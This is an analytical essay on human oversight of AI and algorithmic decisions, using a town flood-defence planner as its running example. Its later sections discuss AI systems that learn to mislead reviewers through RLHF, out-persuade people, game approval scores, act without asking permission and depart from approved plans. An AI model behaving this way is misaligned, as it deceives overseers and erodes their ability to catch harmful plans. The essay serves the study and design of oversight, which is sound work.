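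An agency could find out which kind of office it has by asking independent experts to decide a random sample of the accepted cases again, without seeing the recommendation. They would find no errors in Office A, but errors in about 20% of the accepted profiles in Office B. The agency could also give similar reviewers the same case with different recommendations. If their decisions follow the recommendation either way, the reviewers are adding little. To learn whether reviewers felt free to refuse, the agency would have to look at what happened to those who did.

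Records of what people said while deciding can also help. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, one of their arguments was that the algorithm put too much weight on historical data. A count of overrides would not have shown this pattern, though the reasons people give aren't always the ones that decided the matter.

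### Who takes the blame?

If the village floods, the council can point to the engineer's signature. Passi and Singh call people in her position "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, these people take the blame for failures that others caused.

Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

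Even careful officers could not have made the system reliable, though these officers did make a serious mistake. If 96 of 100 matches are false, an officer who rejects 90% of the false matches and none of the true ones still passes about ten false matches and four true ones, so about 70% of the people she identifies are the wrong ones. Police leaders chose to use a system with that error rate, and an officer reviewing a single match could not reverse their choice.

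Green also argues that a nominal reviewer makes it easier to adopt a bad system. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but agencies can avoid this restriction by having someone click "approve". Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. In his view, such policies reassure the public about algorithms that agencies would otherwise have to improve or abandon.

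One of Green's examples is a court case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it because they could use their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because, it said, the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and judges have no reason to look at scores that can't change any.

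His case against human reviewers is strong for the tools he studied, though he acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of its errors. Much of his evidence comes from predictions about individual people, which are unusually hard to check. A judge never learns whether a defendant she jailed would have reoffended, but an engineer with the data can rerun a flood calculation before anyone builds anything.

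Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. This puts responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. The town could add a simpler protection by recording, next to the engineer's signature, how long she had to check the plan, which documents she saw and whether she could have refused to sign. That record would make it harder for the council to blame her if it hadn't let her check it properly.

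### Authority isn't enough

Even when reviewers are free to reject recommendations, they can let bad ones through. In a study the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were about equally likely to follow the recommendations.

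One likely reason is that a single recommendation seldom looks discriminatory. Suppose software recommends 60% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women. Every woman it turns down resembles some man it also turned down, so no individual case reveals the gap. Someone would need to compare roughly 100 men and 100 women to have a good chance of detecting it. A manager who fills five posts a year will never see that many cases, but her employer could find the pattern in its own records. The employer should therefore check those records itself rather than rely on each manager to notice.

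European law covers part of this problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also advises organisations to train and support these people.

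Article 14 sets no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate, and it doesn't protect a reviewer who refuses. An employer might therefore provide an override button and a training course without learning whether its reviewers catch anything. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits but doesn't mention town planning, so the flood planner may fall outside it.

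The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Asking the public

Residents and villagers usually have even less power than an official reviewer. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, ranked forms of public involvement by how much power they give people. Her ladder has eight rungs:

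| Group | Rungs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control |

"Therapy" means treating people's objections as a problem with their attitude. An example of "placation" is giving a few residents seats on a committee where others can always outvote them. Consultation counts as tokenism because officials can collect opinions and then ignore them.

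Giving people more power over a decision isn't always better. If the 24 households on the resident's street had a veto, they could block flood protection for thousands of other people. An elected council can reasonably ask for advice and then decide for itself. The consultation is empty when the council has already made up its mind, or when nobody can find out what it did with the advice.

Poland's ministry seems to have consulted the public on profiling after it had largely designed the system. It began work in June 2012, tested the questionnaire in 24 job centres in 2013 and seems to have settled the final version that December. On 30 December it published the draft regulation listing the factors the profiling was supposed to consider. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the algorithm apparently shaped the legal criteria, when the criteria should have shaped the algorithm. The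 public also couldn't comment on the scoring formula, because the ministry kept it secret until a watchdog organisation won access through the courts.

Institutions with binding powers had more effect. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified what data the system could use, and the government then abolished profiling. But the ruling was about procedure, so it didn't settle whether the criteria were fair.

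AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers merged similar statements and compiled those with broad support into a "constitution", which they used to train an experimental model. Public input determined most of the constitution's content, although the researchers decided what counted as broad support and wrote the final wording.

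The effect on Anthropic's commercial product was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution already overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the company alone decided which of the rest to adopt.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with the document's recommendations. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI changed the text to address some of the disagreements and postponed or rejected other changes. Participants didn't vote on the wording, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered. Because it worked from combined rankings, it is hard to say how many participants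 influenced the text. On Arnstein's ladder, both exercises were consultations, though Anthropic's experimental model came closer to partnership.

Whoever combines the answers has a lot of power over the result. Konya, Turan and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) that public deliberation could help steer powerful AI. They acknowledge that this requires a rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision, but they don't take a position on which rule is right. Suppose 1,000 townspeople vote on the embankment. All 50 people on the threatened street oppose it, and 800 of the other 950 support it. The plan passes under majority rule, but fails if it needs a majority in every group it would seriously affect. The council can therefore decide the result by picking the rule after seeing the votes. The people downstream aren't counted unless someone decides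 to include them.

The town should therefore choose the voters and the rule in advance. After the consultation it could publish, for each comment, whether the plan changed because of it, already covered it or stayed the same, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. Publishing only a total wouldn't be enough. If the council accepts 40 suggestions about benches and footpaths and rejects the only one about the demolition, it can demolish the street and still truthfully announce that it adopted 98% of the public's ideas.

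## What happens when a planner searches for whatever people will approve?

Even when the town gives its reviewers time, information and real authority to refuse, review can go wrong if the planner looks for plans that these particular reviewers will like. It might draft many plans and submit the one it predicts they will rate highest, or its developers might train it on the reviewers' past ratings. Both methods favour good plans, but they also favour plans that the reviewers overrate.

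### The best-looking plan out of a hundred

The approval score is a reviewer's rating of a plan, which may differ from what the plan is really worth:

approval score = true value + error

Suppose each draft's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 drafts averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

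How much of that is real depends on how much each part varies:

expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the score is error, and the draft that scores 3.5 is worth about 1.8. A reviewer who made no errors would have found a draft worth 2.5.

| Drafts searched | Average score of the best-scoring draft | Its true value | Error |
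|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A longer search finds a better plan, but reviewers also overrate that plan by more. If errors were really this regular, the town could correct for them by halving every score.

Errors are more dangerous when they have a common cause. Suppose 5% of the drafts keep the town dry by sending the water into the village downstream, which the reviewers don't check. These drafts look safer and cheaper than the others, so they score one standard deviation higher on average. If the planner submits a draft at random, the chance that it floods the village is 5%. If the planner submits the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, the chance rises to about 33%, and with 10,000 drafts it rises to about 66%.

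The reviewers are just as careful in all three cases. A catch rate the town measured on ordinary drafts would therefore be too high an estimate for drafts the planner had selected because people were likely to approve them.

### Errors with heavy tails

Huge errors almost never happen when errors follow a bell curve, but they are much more common when errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, as gains and losses on financial markets do. Suppose the chance that a draft's error is greater than x is 1/x². Among 10,000 drafts, the largest error will typically be about 120 and the second largest about 77, while nearly all the true values lie between −4 and 4. The draft with the largest error nearly always gets the highest score, so the top-scoring draft's true value is on average hardly better than that of a draft picked at random.

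Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They assume that error and true value are independent, and consider only plans that score above some threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it was without selection. If the errors have a light enough tail and there is no limit to how good plans can be, the average true value keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

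Their main subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, in the hope of keeping it where the reward model is accurate. If the original model produced some type of output with probability q and the trained one produces it with a small but much higher probability α, the penalty is roughly:

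penalty ≈ α × ln(α / q)

With the 1/x² errors, one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. If training makes such outputs appear once in 1,000 times, the average score rises by at least 10 points, with a penalty of about 0.01. One output in a trillion has an error above a million. If training makes those appear once in 10,000 times, the average score rises by at least 100 points, with a penalty of about 0.002. The model can therefore behave normally nearly all the time and get a very high average score, yet be no more useful than before.

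Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Even a computer search for odd, high-scoring strings of text raised the score only from about 0.3 to 2.2. The models were small and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, so this is modest evidence about reward models in use today.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough either, because the errors may depend on how good the plan is. In one of the paper's examples, scores are exact for very good and very bad outputs but erratic for middling ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. If reviewers rated flood plans like this, the highest scores would go almost entirely to middling plans. True value would stay below 1 no matter how long the planner searched, even though the errors were light-tailed and averaged zero.

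Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed problem. A reviewer who rates plans from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than nine points. But a cap hides differences at both ends of the scale. A plan that overspends badly and a plan that drowns the village might both get a 1, and those ratings wouldn't train a planner to prefer the first.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in ratings by real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

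After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the models were hardly more accurate. The paper reports how often people approved a wrong output, and the catch rates below are 100% minus that figure.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of arguments about the answers | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
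| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the tests people devised. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

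This experiment has serious flaws, which Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the question-answering task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The original paper's first author told the critics that withholding the passage was deliberate and followed earlier work.

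The critics reran one of the three settings with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human reviewers, but they found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

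The two results are compatible. Being right was a good way to earn a high score when the reward model could check an answer against the passage, but otherwise the only way was to sound right. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, proves that RLHF can produce deception when the people giving feedback see only part of what happens. A planner trained on the council's ratings would probably learn to get the budget right, because councillors can check the total, but it might learn only to sound right about the village.

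### Arguing for the plan

A planner can also raise its approval score by arguing well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

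| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. A change like this would turn a refusal into an approval.

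Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent 294 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

People were poor at telling which claims were accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

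The AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, so its advantage extends to decisions that cost people money. People could keep or give away a £1 bonus, and compared with the control group they gave 21p more after talking to an AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

Councillors might be harder to persuade than these participants, who weren't reviewing a plan, weren't responsible for its results, and couldn't send an engineer to check a claim. On the other hand, the researchers told the AI to persuade people, and a planner trained to win approval might learn to do so without being told.

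The council could limit the planner to a short written case and give the same space to an AI arguing against the plan. It could also wait before voting. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a median of ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. No council can wait that long for a flood defence, and the study didn't measure how much of the effect faded within a week or two.

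### When does a planner have reason to ask?

A planner might also avoid the reviewer altogether. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI that aims to satisfy its user's preferences would let the user stop it. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow or refuse it.

For example, a plan might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The planner lacks the information to tell which, but the reviewer may have it. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A perfect reviewer would allow the plan only if it was worth +10, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

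Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad:

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Asking her about the plan is better for her than dropping it if e is below 3/7, or about 43%, and worse if e is above that.

The threshold is lower when the planner is more confident that the plan is good, because the alternative to asking is then to go ahead:

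| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a perfect reviewer | Asking is the best option if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A planner that is certain whether its plan is good has no reason to consult anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the table uses the planner's own estimate of whether the plan is good, and that estimate can be wrong. An overconfident planner would treat a competent engineer like the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue that designers should make AI systems as uncertain about people's preferences as the evidence warrants. Too much uncertainty would make a planner ineffective, especially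 if it had many options to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the person first communicates her preferences and the AI estimates what she wants from that message. If she doesn't always act rationally, the AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Real reviewers usually make one kind of error more than the other. If c is the catch rate and f is the false refusal rate, asking about the plan in the example is worth 6 × (1 − f) − 8 × (1 − c). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. With the 3% false refusal rate assumed earlier, asking reviewers like them would be worth about −1.1, which is slightly better than acting without asking but worse than dropping the plan.

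The original game also assumes that the reviewer knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Half the time the code is compatible only with the old version of her operating system, and half the time only with the new one. The user knows only which version she has, and the assistant knows only which version the code is for.

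| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one. All four cases are equally likely, so this is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The two of them do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes acts without permission even though she is perfectly rational and it wants exactly what she wants.

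She could avoid this by finding out what the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it never does worse by leaving the decision to her. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes it best for the AI to ask less often. The flood planner's calculations and survey data therefore need to reach the engineer in full, and in a form she can use.

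All these games assume that the AI and the person have the same goal, which isn't true of a planner trained to win approval. Such a planner has a strong incentive to ask, because asking is how it gets approval, but it would also gain from choosing plans that reviewers misjudge. In the first example, raising the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 50% would change the value of asking from 3.2 to −1. A planner that always asks for permission can therefore still exceed acceptable bounds.

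### Searching less hard

A planner that searches harder finds more of the reviewers' errors, so one response is to limit the search. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization. The town starts with a distribution of plans that it trusts, such as those human engineers would write. The planner ranks these plans by approval score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the one with the highest score.

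This puts a limit on expected harm. If q is 10%, the planner picks from a tenth of the plans, so no plan can become more than ten times as likely as before. In general:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a plan from the trusted distribution

The limit holds even if nobody knows what the reviewers overlook. A smaller q gives better plans but weakens the limit. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the beginning of this section, the trade-off is:

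| Share of plans the planner picks from (q) | Expected true value | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | no growth |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10 times |
| 1% | 1.9 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step. Suppose again that 5% of ordinary plans would flood the village and that these plans score one standard deviation higher. With q at 10%, the chosen plan has about an 18% chance of flooding the village, although the limit allows 50%. The chance was 66% when the planner picked the best of 10,000 drafts.

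18% is still more than three times as bad as picking a human plan at random. Quantilization limits how much worse things can get, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that people already make often. The town also couldn't commission thousands of human plans, so it would probably use a model that imitates them. If people propose a disastrous plan once in 100,000 tries and the model does so once in 1,000, the limit on expected harm is 100 times looser than the town thinks.

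The risk of disaster also adds up over many decisions. If one trusted plan in 100,000 leads to disaster and q is 10%, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per decision, but it could reach about 1% over 100 decisions.

The method also makes original plans unlikely, because the planner can only choose what the trusted distribution contains. A very small q doesn't help if errors have heavy tails, because it means picking at random from everything above a high score, and Kwa and colleagues proved that the gain from this kind of selection can vanish.

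### Rewarding steps when the planner takes them

Training on final approval can also teach a planner to prepare the ground early. Suppose it first chooses where to survey the river and later submits a plan. If it surveys only the town's side, the flood map will leave out the village and the reviewers will see nothing wrong. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| First step | Overseer's rating of the step itself | Approval of the final plan |
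|---|---|---|
| Survey the whole valley | 6 | 5 |
| Survey only the town's side | 3 | 9 |

Training on final approval favours the narrow survey. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove this incentive. An overseer rates each step by how useful she expects it to be, and training rewards the step with that rating alone, whether or not the step later helps win approval. The planner therefore learns to survey the whole valley.

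The overseer can still think far ahead. She might give a high rating to an expensive survey because she expects it to prevent trouble in 20 years. But the planner can't get a higher rating from consequences she hasn't foreseen.

This works only if she recognises a bad step when she sees it on its own. If she has never thought about the village, she may give the narrow survey a 7 because it is cheap. A planner that does all its work in one step could also fool her, since MONA removes only the incentive for schemes that unfold over several steps. And if she raised her ratings for steps that had led to approved plans in the past, that incentive would return.

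The planner also gets no reward for good steps if the person judging them can't foresee their value. This could be a serious problem, given how poorly experts predicted which research ideas would work. An engineer might rate the wetland as a waste of money until a trial showed how much water it held. Trials could still help if people used the results to understand what makes a wetland effective, rather than just rewarding whatever had scored well.

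### Setting formal limits in advance

A third approach, the "open agency architecture" proposed by the researcher davidad, takes approval out of the search. People would write down limits in a formal language, and the AI would have to prove that its plan satisfies them. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains how this would work.

AI models first help experts build a detailed mathematical model of the world, which people check line by line. Other models help people express what they want to avoid, such as an increase in anyone's chance of dying. Because different groups want different things, they must bargain over the goals and limits. The developers then train a planner inside the simulated world and use software to prove that its behaviour stays within the limits. People examine the result with other safety methods before using it. In the real world, the planner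 delegates small tasks to agents that each have a time limit.

The town could try something similar on a small scale. Its limit might be that no house in the valley, inside or outside the town, should have more than a 1% chance of flooding in any year. The planner would have to prove this for every reasonable model of the river, as the architecture also considers the worst case among several models. If the risk to a house in the village is 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.9% under three models, the average of 0.9% would pass, but the worst case would fail. The software would check only the proof, so persuasive writing wouldn't help the planner.

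Kolly and Segerie list several assumptions behind the full plan. The world model has to be accurate enough that safe behaviour in the simulation is also safe in reality. Fairly simple limits have to be enough to prevent catastrophe, much as keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing even if nobody understands the music. Software has to be able to prove claims about large AI systems. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. However, such proofs worked only in simple environments for planners that act over time.

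They also see practical obstacles. One specialist said that only three people in the world fully understood the mathematics, so checking the model line by line would be very hard. Major AI companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more while the work went on. Nobody has settled who would take part in the bargaining or how much weight each group would get. Davidad has since developed the idea into a research programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

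Formal limits don't solve the selection problem either. A planner that searches for plans that pass the proof will tend to find any that pass because the world model is wrong. If the model treats the village's old flood bank as sound when it is full of rabbit burrows, the search will favour plans that put water against that bank, since they look cheap and provably safe. Checking the worst case among several river models doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake.

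People would therefore have to do most of their work before planning begins, when they decide what the model includes and which harms the limits cover. Villagers who know about the burrows need a say at that stage, because the council may have little reason to ask them once it has a finished plan with a valid proof.

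## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

The council can't design a flood defence, but it hopes to recognise a bad one. Review of AI plans depends on a similar hope, because the people who check a plan usually couldn't have made it.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, describes three requirements for a very capable AI that carries out tasks for people, including that they can check its plans. First, the user's examples, answers and instructions must let the AI identify outcomes in which the task is done. Second, the AI must find a plan that leads to such an outcome without bad side effects. Third, the user must be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

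Even if a flood planner did the first two perfectly, the council might be unable to tell its safe plan from a dangerous one, and would then have to accept both or refuse both. The council's questions may not reveal the danger, either because it never asks about the village downstream or because it asks and gets a false answer.

### Puzzles, proofs and programs

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the examples of sudoku, crosswords and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly try out. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses prime numbers. Someone looking for two primes that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime in turn, succeeding on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. With two 1,000-digit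 primes, a computer can still check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

People chose these examples because they are easy to check, so they are weak evidence about problems in general. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can write a computer program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can work out, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

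A client who needs a program that stops can get round this by sending back any program she isn't sure about. The town could likewise refuse every plan that its engineer can't follow. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are unacceptable, and the engineer can follow 600 of the 980 acceptable plans but none of the other 400. She would refuse all 20 unacceptable plans, but also 380 acceptable ones. If she wrongly thought she understood two of the unacceptable plans, 2 of the 602 she approved would be unacceptable, or about 0.3%. This policy would reject more good plans as planners improve, because more of their best plans will rely on things the engineer doesn't know.

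Mathematicians at least agree on what counts as a proof, and software can check one written in a formal language. But mathematicians can still miss a flaw when they check a proof by reading it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

There is no agreed test for a good flood plan, and some of its faults might not show for decades:

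| What the council wants to know | How it could find out | When a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan fit the budget? | Add up the costs | When the bills arrive |
| Will the embankment hold? | Rerun the engineering calculations | In the next large flood |
| Will anyone outside the town flood? | Extend the river model downstream, if somebody thinks of it | In the next large flood |
| Is saving the street worth £3 million more? | Ask people, who may disagree | Possibly never |

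Checking the first two is a bit like checking a proof. Most of the work in checking the third is thinking of the question, and no calculation can settle the fourth.

### Chairs, fridges and hidden flaws

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that checking is generally easier. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) reports that Christiano sometimes sums this up as "verification is easier than generation". For example, scientists can recognise a good paper they couldn't have written, and customers can test a computer chip they couldn't have designed. If this holds widely, people can hand difficult work to AI systems and check the results. According to Wentworth, Christiano expects people to delegate even AI safety research.

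Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong, and he cites the objects in his house as evidence. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or his fridge, and studied it closely, he would expect to find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He bought it anyway because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix the flaws. For example, someone whose screen is badly placed doesn't notice that she is bending her neck to see it. Her neck hurts hours later, and she may not connect the pain with the screen.

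A commenter on the essay objects that Wentworth has shown only that checking isn't easy, which doesn't refute the claim that it is easier than producing. The commenter adds that hardly anyone could build a better fridge than the one they bought. Wentworth replies that, with AI, one property people can't check is enough to block delegation if their survival depends on it.

Both points can be true. Suppose designing the flood defence takes 5,000 hours of expert work and checking it properly takes 500. Checking takes a tenth of the work, but a town with only 50 hours of expert time still can't do it. The town may well get a better plan by delegating the design than by drawing its own. But whether that plan stays within acceptable bounds depends on the property that is hardest to check. For example, reviewers might catch 99% of plans that break the budget but miss 55% of those that flood the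 village.

The experiments on judging research ideas give each side some support. Experts' ratings of untested ideas were nearly useless for predicting results, but reviewers of the finished work noticed problems that the earlier reviewers had missed. Delegation therefore looks safer when people can try the result before they rely on it. Trials can still miss problems, and another contributor to the discussion lists ideas, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose problems emerged only after huge development efforts.

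A fridge manufacturer also doesn't want to hide a fatal flaw. If an AI planner tried to hide one, reviewers couldn't assume they would spot it as often as they spot ordinary mistakes. A critic could help, since people can easily confirm a security hole once someone has demonstrated it.

### Plans too powerful to check

Yudkowsky has since argued that people can't do the checking his definition calls for when a plan is powerful enough. He makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers from AI that he wrote in 2022 and revised in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is mainly concerned with "pivotal acts", steps drastic enough to end the danger that someone will build a catastrophic AI.

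He argues that an AI that is better than people in some field considers options they would never think of, and that its actions play out in a world nobody fully understands. If people couldn't have found a plan themselves, it must depend on something the AI knows and they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. People could fully understand an AI's plans in advance only if it were much weaker than they are in that field.

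He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

But they could build one and feel the air. People can often test a plan they don't understand if they can try it on a small scale first. However, a test mostly reveals the effects they are looking for. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s, and the fridges worked very well. Chemists didn't warn that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

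Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a single drastic act that nobody can rehearse. It is weaker for ordinary plans, because a reviewer only has to rule out the effects that would make a plan unacceptable, not predict every effect. For example, an engineer can approve a bridge without knowing how it will affect where people shop.

If AI becomes safe through thousands of small advances, people might be able to check each one and never have to judge a pivotal act. Yudkowsky denies that any plan people could check would be powerful enough to remove the danger. His claim is about how drastic the remedy has to be, and the difficulty of checking drastic plans doesn't show that one is necessary.

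### Plans that branch, and agents that depart from them

A written plan reads as one fixed sequence of events, but carrying it out involves choices that depend on what happens along the way. The flood plan might include the step "survey the riverbank, then choose the foundations", and nobody can check the choice of foundations until the planner has made it.

A plan with ten such points and three possible outcomes at each can unfold in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 25 working weeks. She could instead approve the planner's method of choosing, but then she would have to assess its judgement, which is harder than assessing a particular embankment.

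The council could also approve each choice as it comes up, which would take ten decisions. But an early decision could remove the good options from a later one. If contractors demolish the street before the survey is finished, and the survey then shows that the embankment would be far too expensive, the council can still switch to the wetland but can't save the homes. Reviewers should therefore ask whether each stage looks sensible in itself and which later choices it would rule out.

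Approving a plan doesn't make an AI follow it, even if the plan has no branches. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, for example, a research agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Better plan review can't prevent the harm an AI does by departing from its approved plan. Suppose 2% of plans are unacceptable and reviewers catch 95% of them. About 0.1% of approved plans would then be unacceptable. If the AI departs from its approved plan 5% of the time, and one departure in ten does unacceptable harm, departures would cause such harm in another 0.5% of cases. Perfect reviewers would eliminate only the 0.1%.

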